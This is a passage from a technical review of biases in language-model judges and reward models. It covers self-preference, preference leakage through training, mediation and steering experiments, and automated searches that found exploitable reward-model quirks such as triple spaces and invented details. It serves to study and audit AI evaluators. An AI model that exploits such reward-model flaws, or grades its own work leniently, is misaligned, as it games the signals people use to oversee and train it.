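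Proxies from the judge's own family could also hide a bias. If Qwen2.5-72B favors everything Qwen models write, a smaller Qwen model's wrong answer will get the same bonus, and the subtraction will remove it. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded these proxies, the average excess rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3 points. The small change supports the overall result, but an average over many judges could hide a larger change in one family.

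### Judges and the models they taught

A judge may also favor a model trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the resulting students.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate of teacher i's student when teacher j is the judge, and let M(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score is the average over both students of

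[W(i, i) − M(i)] / M(i).

If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other teacher's student 40%, the score is 20%. Because both teachers judge the same answers, a difference in the students' quality can't by itself produce a positive score.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Every large score involves Gemini, so using a teacher as the judge does not always cause leakage. A noisy judge could also raise the score, as it could in the summary experiment. If GPT-4o correctly preferred its own student 70% of the time and Gemini chose at random, the score would be 21%.

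Li and colleagues provide better evidence by varying how closely the judge is related to the teacher. The table gives average scores for Mistral students in the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison.

| Relation between judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
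| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The middle range covers two versions of the experiment, one with the original prompts and one with new ones. A preference can therefore pass through two generations of training. The older judges in the last row were also weaker, so relatedness may not be the only cause of the decline.

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on pairs that included an answer from a related student model, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the other model. This bias would be hard to notice on a leaderboard because the judge and the favored model can have different names and makers. For example, LLM-jp's models were trained on answers from gpt-oss-120b, so it would be a doubtful judge of them.

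### Self-preference under rubrics

A rubric divides a grade into separate yes-or-no criteria, which should leave less room for a general preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains a comma or a piece of code passes a test. Let O(J, G) be the share of the criteria failed by model G that judge J wrongly marks as met. Their measure is

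O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G.

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with its own answers as with other models' answers. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were significant. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly. The ratio could mean that it passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models'. Its failures may also be harder to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. Among the hardest programs, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but gpt-oss-120b's fell to 1.1, which is indistinguishable from no bias.

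This control measures difficulty for the average judge, not for GPT-5. When GPT-5 writes an incorrect program, it has often misunderstood something, whereas most of the other models' failures are on problems GPT-5 may have solved. GPT-5 might therefore approve the same bug regardless of which model wrote it. Comparing its verdicts on its own failures with its verdicts on other models' failures of the same tests would settle this, as the Evaluator Quality Baseline does for pairs.

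On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference and subtracted each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 still overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, Gemma-3-4B by 10.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick showed essentially no self-preference. Gemma-3-4B also overrated the two larger models in its family by 6 to 8 points, but GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, both from OpenAI, slightly underrated each other.

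Four or five points could reverse the order of two closely matched models. A panel of judges from different families reduced the bias in the IFEval tests without eliminating it. Self-preference was also clearly weaker when judges used rubrics than when they compared two answers directly, although asking for a single overall score reduced it about as much.

### Newer judges

Few tests with careful controls cover the frontier models of late 2026, and their results conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores ten judges gave to their own answers and to other models' answers. The raw gap was +0.86 points for GPT-5.5, +0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.67 for Grok 4.3, all statistically significant. These gaps reflect differences in answer quality as well as bias, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared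 once controls were applied. These judges are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis now uses.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more persistent effect on medical questions. For each answer, it compared the rank given by the judge that wrote it with the ranks outside judges gave the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favorably than the outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. For seven of the eight, the effect remained when the judges had no rubric.

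This design removes the proxies' style problem because every judge grades the same text, but it doesn't remove shared error. A model that is mistaken about a drug dose will write the wrong dose and then approve of it, while outside judges mark it down. The proxies address shared error but not style, so a convincing test would need both controls at once.

Self-preference may also depend on the task. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used a panel of frontier models to grade answers that included the panel's own. The judges showed no strong tendency to report lower failure rates for their own families' models than for others. The comparisons between models also stayed stable under different ways of combining the judges, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. It was the least stable judge and agreed least with human annotators.

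## By what route does a bias reach the verdict?

A judge may favor its own answer because the wording is familiar, because it identifies the answer as its own, or because it would make the same mistake again. Removing authors' names helps only if the judge responds to names, and rewriting answers helps only if it responds to wording. If the judge is repeating its own mistake, using a different judge is the remedy. Mediation analysis is the standard way to divide a total effect among these routes.

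### Direct and indirect effects

Let A be 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if another model did. Let M be a mediator, here the familiarity of the wording, and let Y be the score. M(a) is the wording that author a would use, and Y(a, m) is the score of an answer by author a with wording m. The three standard quantities are

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

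natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The direct effect is how much the verdict changes when the author switches from the other model to the judge but the wording stays as the other model would have written it. The indirect effect is how much the verdict changes when the other model remains the author but the wording switches to what the judge would have written.

Suppose the judge and another model make the same points in their answers. The wording is familiar to the judge in 80% of its own answers and 30% of the other model's. The mean scores are as follows.

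| Author | Unfamiliar wording | Familiar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| The judge | 6.2 | 7.6 |

The judge's own answers average 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 6.2 = 7.32, and the other model's average 0.3 × 7.0 + 0.7 × 6.0 = 6.30, so the total effect is 1.02 points. If 30% of the judge's answers had familiar wording, they would average 6.62, so the direct effect is 6.62 − 6.30 = 0.32 points. If 80% of the other model's answers had familiar wording, they would average 6.80, so the indirect effect is 6.80 − 6.30 = 0.50 points.

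These two effects add up to 0.82. The remaining 0.20 of the 1.02 is an interaction, because familiar wording adds 1.0 points to another model's answer but 1.4 to the judge's own. Some analysts count the interaction as part of the indirect effect, which then comes to 0.70.

A "direct" effect is one that does not pass through this mediator. In a blind test the judge sees only the text, so authorship can affect the score only through it. The direct effect of 0.32 must therefore come from some other feature of the answers, such as their formatting or opinions.

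### Why ordinary data rarely suffice

The quantity Y(1, M(0)) is the score of an answer that the judge wrote in the wording another model would have used. Ordinary data contain no such answers, so an analyst who wants to estimate it needs four assumptions:

- No unmeasured factor affects both authorship and the score.
- No unmeasured factor affects both authorship and the wording.
- Among answers by the same author, no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the score.
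- Authorship does not change anything else that affects both the wording and the score.

Both kinds of wording must also occur often enough with both authors.

Having both models answer the same questions makes the two assumptions about authorship plausible. The assumption about wording and score is harder to meet, because easy questions may produce both stock phrases and correct answers. An analyst can partly correct for this by measuring question difficulty.

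The last assumption is the main obstacle. Training gives a model habits of style that make its text both familiar to the model and easy for it to recognize. Authorship therefore affects style, and style affects familiarity. If recognition raises the score, style also affects the score through recognition. Collecting more answers does not help. A judge's own answers may also almost never have unfamiliar wording, because a model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability.

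An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by setting the mediator directly. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They studied whether GPT-2 continued a sentence about a nurse, for example, with "she" or "he". Their mediators were parts of the network, such as single neurons. They recorded a neuron's value on one version of a sentence and inserted it while the model processed another version. This gives Y(0, M(1)) for that neuron exactly, which nobody could observe in a study of people. The method does not show what the neuron represents, so a neuron that carries part of an effect could represent familiarity, recognition or something else.

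### Rival explanations of self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favor their own answers because they recognize them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity instead in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens).

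A text has lower perplexity when a model assigns its tokens higher probability. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. This is a correlation, so the higher ratings could be due to some other feature that low-perplexity answers tend to have.

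Two other explanations are that the judge favors a style it happens to share with the author, and that it agrees with the answer. Each explanation implies different experimental results.

| Explanation | What the judge favors | Effect of a false author label | Effect of putting both answers in one style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Text it identifies as its own | The verdict follows the label | Preference falls if recognition falls |
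| Familiarity | Text it finds predictable | None | Preference falls, unless the content is also more predictable |
| Shared style | Its own manner of writing, whoever uses it | None | Preference disappears |
| Shared belief | The answer it would give itself | None | Preference remains |

More than one of these can be true. Li and colleagues found that some judges favor models trained on the judges' own answers. This counts against self-recognition in its strict form, because the judge did not write those models' answers. It fits familiarity and shared style better, although a judge might also mistake the text of a model trained on its answers for its own.

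### Changing the author's name

A tester can isolate the effect of believed authorship by changing only the authorship label in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues did this with pairs of news summaries, labeling each pair either correctly or with the labels swapped. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the CNN/DailyMail articles, and none for Llama 2.

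*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* repeated the test with ten newer judges and removed writing style by having the models select text instead of writing it. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 single sentences. The judges then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria.

For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, some of which shared a selection. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally when it did not know who wrote either. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labeled as its own and once labeled as another language model's. The self-label raised the average score by 0.43 points. The true author made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence about self-preference because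 the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own blind scores.

Six of the ten judges scored work higher than they had blind when it was labeled as their own, and lower when it was labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, but the drop was smaller under its own.

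The labels named no models because a model's name also carries a reputation. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Llama-3.1-8B gave ordinary answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. Putting "GPT-4:" in front of the same answers barely changed the average, to 5.85, but "GPT-2:" lowered it to 5.46. If GPT-4 had been the judge, a tester could easily have mistaken a similar gap between the two labels for self-preference.

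The label effect also appeared when the ten judges scored research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so its effect varied by criterion.

Familiarity and style cannot explain these results, because the text was the same under both labels. The experiments show that believed authorship can change a score, which matters wherever a system tells a judge that it is reviewing its own work. They do not show how much believed authorship contributes without labels. Suppose a judge attributes 60% of its own answers and 50% of other models' answers to itself. If a label changes the score by 0.43 points and each attribution has the same effect, recognition adds only 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.04 points to the gap between the judge's average scores for its own answers and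 for other models' answers.

Recognition also depends on whether the judge gets the answers together or one at a time. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy when given two side by side. When given a single summary, it almost always answered that it had not written it. Recognition could therefore be important in pairwise comparison and almost irrelevant in single-answer grading.

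The researchers also used their blind test as evidence against familiarity. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, so each model's choices followed a recognizable pattern. A judge's own selections should then have been the most familiar to it, yet self-preference disappeared after controls for quality and for the judges' severity. But every selection used sentences from the same list, so no model's selections had wording more typical of that model. Familiar wording and shared style therefore both predict no self-preference in this case, and the blind result does not help much in choosing between the explanations.

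### Changing the wording

The synonym swaps by Mahbub and Feng are better suited to this question. Their models read passages of about 4,200 words, chose one of four answers to a question, and gave a short reason. When the judge was wrong and its rival was right, the judge's tendency to choose its own answer correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to identify that answer as its own. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both tendencies.

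Self-recognition and familiarity both predict this result. The judge had generated those words because it assigned them high probability, so replacing them with synonyms would usually make the text less predictable to it. The results for the four additional judges help separate the two explanations.

| Judge | Recognizes its own answer | After the swap | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | After the swap |
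|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Mistral hardly ever identified its own answer, yet it chose that answer in 73% of the cases where Mistral was wrong. It also gained the most from the swap, although its recognition rate barely changed. The comparison is rough because the recognition rates cover all pairs, not just those where the judge was wrong. Still, it suggests that a judge can strongly favor its own answer without being able to identify it.

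The coding test supports the same conclusion. When another model restyled Llama-3.3-70B's incorrect programs without changing what they did, Llama's accuracy in judging them against GPT-3.5's correct programs rose from 23% to 55%. Its recognition rate was about 14% both before and after. The percentages imply a sample of only about 22 programs, but accuracy also rose against two other rivals while recognition stayed exactly the same.

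The network might respond to signs of its own authorship that it fails to report when asked, but this version of the self-recognition explanation is very hard to distinguish from one based on familiarity.

The swaps can also affect correct votes. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. A general bonus for a judge's own answers would produce this pattern, because it helps a judge whose answers are usually right.

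When judges paraphrased their rivals' answers, recognition and illegitimate self-preference both rose. If the judges merely liked their own style, self-preference would have fallen, so Mahbub and Feng attribute the rise to shared belief.

This result is weaker evidence against the familiarity explanation than it seems, because perplexity depends on content as well as wording. A judge that would pick B as the correct option will assign higher perplexity to an argument for C, even one written in its own style. Familiarity and agreement on the correct option then predict the same verdict. Measuring the perplexity of both answers before and after the paraphrase would at least show whether the paraphrase had closed the familiarity gap.

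Mahbub and Feng also tried to put style in conflict with belief. They had the judge write a reason for its rival's option, and the rival write one for the judge's option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the reason for it, while the two weaker judges tended to prefer the rival's reasoning. Mahbub and Feng think the stronger judges preferred their own style. But stronger models probably write more convincing reasons, so a judge that ignored style and followed the better argument would behave in much the same way.

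In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a third style, either "attractive" or humorous, which avoids favoring either author. They again measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave itself minus the win rate neutral judges gave it. With the attractive style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B.

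On these numbers, style appears to explain some of the preference but not all of it. The large drop for Llama-3.1-8B is the least convincing evidence, because its rival was the much stronger 70B model. If DeepSeek's rewriting made the two models' answers more equal in quality, the neutral win rate would have moved toward 50%, and the measure would have fallen even for a judge that chose at random.

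### Training the judge

Another option is to change the judge and keep the answers fixed. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles, and both then did so more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. The effect carried over from one news dataset to the other.

They tested two alternative explanations. Fine-tuning might have increased self-preference regardless of its content, so they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Fine-tuning might also have improved the models' summaries, but the judges slightly preferred the old summaries, giving the new ones an average preference of 0.46.

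A simpler possibility is that the model learned to name its own summary whenever it sees two. The training examples showed two summaries and rewarded the model for naming its own, and the preference test used the same layout with a different question. Recognition and preference would then rise together only because training had taught the model to answer both questions the same way. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

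Chen, Wang and colleagues made two judges more alike by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Self-preference then fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. Shared training can align style, beliefs and quality together, so the result fits several explanations. The researchers also found that each of two Llama models attended more to its own answers than the other model did. This difference could be a by-product of the preference rather than a cause, because the researchers did not change the attention.

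### Steering the judge's activations

Steering changes a judge's hidden state while the judge reads an unchanged prompt. If h is the hidden state at some layer and v is a direction of length one, the experimenter replaces h with

h + αv,

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength and sign of the push.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B while it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided which summary was better. The simplest steering vector was the average hidden state when the judge voted without bias, minus the average when it voted with bias. The paper also trained a vector to produce the desired votes, and compared both vectors with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the share of votes that each method reversed when the prompt did not say who wrote each summary.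 The last row is a hypothetical judge that always votes for its rival.

| Method | Wrong votes for itself | Correct votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Always votes for the rival | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The averaged vector reversed 97% of the wrong votes, but it also reversed 87% of the judge's correct votes for its own summary. Always choosing the other summary would give similar results, so the vector may mostly encode "choose the other summary" rather than the bias. The trained vector did no better, reversing about half of all correct votes. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear pattern.

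*Inside the Unfair Judge* provides much more detailed evidence, but for biases other than self-preference. It tested seven judges on seven kinds of cue, including invented reviewer ratings, missing citations and notes about the author's identity, and examined the activations of three of the judges.

To find the directions, the researchers took pairs of answers that differed only in a cue, kept those where the cue moved the score by at least two points, and compared the hidden states within each pair. For the five cues they analyzed this way in Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction explained 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences between hidden states, and five directions explained 83% to 89%. This is a simple structure for a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions.

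They then steered along these directions. The table shows how far scores moved on the ten-point scale, measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Cue | Cue written in the prompt | Steering with its own vector | With another cue's vector | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reviewer ratings | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
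| Disreputable author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| "Raw AI output" note | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Steering in random directions at the same strength had little effect, so the direction matters. A vector for a different cue had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the matching vector, which suggests that the biases are partly shared and partly specific. For the three cues the researchers tried, steering in the opposite direction on answers that contained the cue closed 52% to 62% of the gap. It closed 45% to 54% on examples they had not used to find the direction.

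These experiments show that steering along the directions can change verdicts, but not that a cue normally acts through them. In the table, steering moved scores about twice as far as the cue did because the researchers chose the strongest steering that kept the output valid and the ranking of the answers reasonably intact. Reverse steering leaves the same doubt, since pushing a score up could offset the cue's effect without changing the route by which the cue lowered it.

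Mediation analysis offers a more direct test. Run the judge once on the plain answer and once on the answer with the cue, and call the hidden states h₀ and h₁. Then repeat the second run with the hidden state

h₁ + (v · h₀ − v · h₁)v.

This state has the plain answer's value along v and the cued answer's value in every other direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, poor reviewer ratings lowered the average score by 1.56 points. If the drop shrank to 0.40 after the replacement, 1.16 points of the effect would depend on v. *Inside the Unfair Judge* leaves tests of this kind to later work and claims only that the directions are sufficient to change scores.

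### Can unusual activations reveal a bias with no name?

Finding a bias direction requires examples of the bias, so it is no use against a bias that nobody has thought of. A more general approach is to measure how far a hidden state lies from those of ordinary answers. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states for ordinary answers, the Mahalanobis distance is

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

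It measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction, and computing it does not require a list of biases.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* tested whether this distance could predict when a cue would lower Llama-3.1-8B's score by at least one point. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lowered score as more suspicious than a random fair one, where chance is 0.5. Distance alone reached 0.71, compared with about 0.85 for a detector that used the known bias directions and 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini, which read only the text.

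An AUC of 0.71 is useful but weak for flagging individual lowered scores. If the distances for fair and lowered scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the fair scores would catch about 31% of the lowered ones. With an AUC of 0.85, it would catch about 57%.

However, the study did not test the detectors on an unnamed bias. Three of the nine question sets were new to them, but the cues were the same seven kinds as in training. A better test would train a detector on six kinds of cue and try it on the seventh. Partial success is plausible, because steering with one cue's vector also changed the scores for another. But the seven cues have a lot in common. Four are short notes attached to an otherwise unchanged answer, and an unnamed bias might look nothing like that.

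Distance from the average hidden state also cannot reveal a bias toward a common feature. Suppose half of all ordinary answers end with a question, and the judge gives those answers an extra half point. Their hidden states help set the average, so their distance from it would not single them out. A bias toward length or bold text could go undetected for the same reason. Conversely, a poem or an answer in a rare language might lie far from the average even if the judge grades it fairly.

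The method is therefore most promising for rare cues, such as a strange note that a model learns to add during training. An auditor could read the most distant answers, look for something they share, and test it by rewriting the answers. The distance does not show what to look for, unlike sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features that people can try to interpret.

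## Can an automated search find a bias that no one has named?

A tester who rewrites answers has to know which attribute to change, but an automated search leaves that choice to a language model. Most searches work in three steps. A model studies material such as answers and their scores, and proposes attributes that the evaluator may favor. A model then rewrites answers to create counterfactual pairs for each attribute, and the evaluator judges them. Finally, the search keeps the attributes that satisfy a statistical rule.

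A search can try hundreds of proposals, including bad ones, because the later steps test them. But hundreds of tests produce false alarms. If a search tested 320 attributes and the evaluator ignored all of them, about 16 would still look like biases at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Holm's version, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/320, the next with 0.05/319 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both corrections make weak biases harder to detect. A search can reduce this problem by proposing attributes on one set of prompts and testing only the best few on another, because the correction then counts only those few.

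### Searching with two scores

Wang and colleagues built a search of this kind in February 2026 and applied it to the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. A reward model's preference is a bias only if it is a mistake, so they measure two things for each attribute A:

R(A) = average of [reward with A − reward without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which a reference judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half.

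An attribute A is a bias if adding it raises the average reward (R(A) > 0) but the reference judge prefers the version with it in fewer than half of pairs (J(A) < 0.5). For example, if emojis raise the reward by 0.3 on average but the judge prefers the emoji version in only 20% of pairs, the reward model's preference for emojis is a bias. If the judge prefers that version in 70% of pairs, the search treats emojis as an improvement. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human judgment, so the search cannot find a bias that Claude shares with the reward model.

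Each search covers one of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or ideas for TikTok videos. Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and describes features that distinguish them.

Wang and colleagues do not tell the model that the goal is to find reward model biases, because it might then list already known biases. They also reverse the scores and ask for features of the low-scoring answers, so the model looks for flaws in answers that the reward model actually scored highly.

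After merging similar proposals, the search has 64 attributes. GPT-5-mini adds each one to a sample of answers to estimate R(A) and J(A). The search discards some of the attributes with the lowest R(A) and the highest J(A), then keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier. An attribute is on this frontier if no other attribute does at least as well on both measures and better on one. For example, an attribute with R = 0.9 and J = 0.2 and another with R = 0.4 and J = 0.03 can both be on the frontier, but one with R = 0.3 and J = 0.3 cannot, because the first has a higher R and a lower J.

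A model then writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the next round selects from both the variations and the originals. After five rounds, the search has tested 320 attributes and kept ten.

Wang and colleagues validate the ten on prompts that the search has not used, with rewriters from three companies. They pool the results and require both R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5 to be significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction. They then remove by hand any duplicates and any attributes that people would not find undesirable, which leaves 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

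A final test used a third set of prompts and a stricter rule. For each attribute, Wang and colleagues computed one p-value per rewriter, took the middle of the three, doubled it, and multiplied by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. The result had to be below 0.01 for both the reward model and the reference judge. This required p-values below 0.01/34, or about 0.0003, from at least two rewriters, so a quirk of one rewriter was not enough to confirm a bias. Ten of the 17 candidates passed.

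### From typos to triple spaces

The search found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher reward to an answer with three spaces between words. It took four generations to find this attribute, on prompts that ask for the assistant's opinion about politics.

| Generation | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
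| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The discovery began by chance, when one of the sampled answers contained a typo. The reward model penalized both typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias. They could survive in the search because Claude almost always judged against them. J(A) cannot fall below zero, so only another attribute at zero could have displaced doubled words from the frontier. The next variation changed the spacing but not the words, and the reward went up. If the search had kept only attributes with a positive R(A), it would have dropped this line of variations in the first generation.

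By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.41 points means the reward model prefers the triple-spaced version with a probability of about 60%. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on their other topics, the bias appeared in most but not all of the topics with conversational prompts that call for plain text.

This is good evidence that a search can find an unnamed bias, because few testers would think to put triple spaces on a checklist. The edit is also unusually clean, since every word stays the same and a simple program could make it without a rewriter. The practical importance of this bias is less certain. Training can reward triple spaces only if the model sometimes produces them, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained against the reward model may never learn to use them, because its normal answers are so far from having them.

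They also checked whether several rounds of search work better than one. Three versions of the search each tested 320 attributes per topic, over five rounds, three rounds or one. The five-round version found the strongest and most varied biases, and the one-round version did worst. But this is weak evidence, because each version ran only once and only six topics produced any results. The path to triple spaces is a better argument for repeated rounds, since none of the sampled answers had triple spaces.

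### What the other candidates show

Some candidates were specific versions of a broader problem. On questions about made-up events, the search produced the hypothesis that the reward model favors a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then wrote a more general attribute by hand: including specific invented details about the event. These details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, a gap that corresponds to a 93% preference, but Claude preferred the answers that contained them in only 15.6% of pairs. Unlike triple spaces, invented details already appear in language models' answers, so training could easily reinforce them.

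Other candidates are harder to interpret. On conspiracy theories, the reward model appeared to give higher scores to answers that included advice to see a mental health professional if the topic causes distress. In one printed example, adding this advice to the answer "I can't help with that." took it from 5 words to 18. Adding almost any relevant sentence to a bare refusal might raise its score. In another example, the original answer was a five-word refusal to help someone sneak into a concert, and the rewriter added common mistakes that get gatecrashers caught. Rewriters were told to keep the approximate length, which is impossible with such short answers. A placebo that added a different harmless sentence would show whether the particular attribute matters.

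### Asking a judge to explain its mistakes

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in judges using pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. It starts with a library of seven known biases and extends it using a larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B.

In each round, the teacher draws a bias from the library and rewrites the worse answer to exploit it, while trying to keep the answer's conclusion. If the bias is a preference for longer answers, for example, the teacher might pad a wrong solution. The judge then chooses an answer and explains why. If it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, because defending a mistake may reveal more of what caused it. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees, and merges any that overlap.

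The search tests each new candidate bias on JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct answers. The teacher rewrites every wrong answer to appeal to that bias. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the search adds the candidate to its library, where the next round can use it.

In at most four rounds, the search accepted 14 to 48 biases per model, with the fewest for Qwen3-8B and the most for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly match the source text. The rewrites raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points across seven judges. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 37.7% to 47.8%.

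These counts depend as much on the search as on the judges. The search accepted 19 biases for Llama-3.1-8B with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, and 29 with the usual teacher. On a different dataset, one round found 12 biases in Mistral-7B with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges have fewer biases, but stronger judges also make fewer mistakes, which leaves the teacher with fewer explanations to read.

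A judge's explanation may also leave out the real cause of its verdict. It can still suggest a bias to test, because the suggestion doesn't need to come from a reliable source as long as the test is sound.

### Is a rise in errors enough?

The acceptance rule requires only that rewriting the answers raise the error rate, by any amount. JudgeBench has 620 pairs. Suppose a candidate bias is imaginary, but rewording the answers flips 20% of verdicts at random. The net effect of those 124 flips on the error rate has a standard deviation of √124/620, or 1.8 percentage points. The error rate would rise slightly for about half of all such candidates, and they would enter the library.

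With the same assumptions, the rise would have to be about 3 points to pass a one-sided test at 5%, and about 5.5 points to pass after a Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates. Llama-3.1-8B's average rise of 10.8 points is well above both thresholds, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's average of 4.5 is above only the first. Qwen2.5-1.5B is also the judge with the most accepted biases, and its error rate before any rewriting was 48.6%, barely better than chance.

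The average rise is also somewhat inflated, because Lai and colleagues measured it on the same pairs they used to select the biases. The average leaves out candidates that happened to lower the error rate. But in the example, such luck would produce a rise of only about 1.4 points, so it cannot explain most of the 6.9.

The missing placebo is a more serious problem. A large model rewrote every wrong answer, and it may have made the answers more persuasive in ways unrelated to the bias it was supposed to add. Wang and colleagues' rule gives some protection against this, because general polish would tend to influence the reference judge too and push J(A) above 0.5. The JudgeBench labels show that the judge was wrong to choose the rewritten answer, but not that the named bias caused the error.

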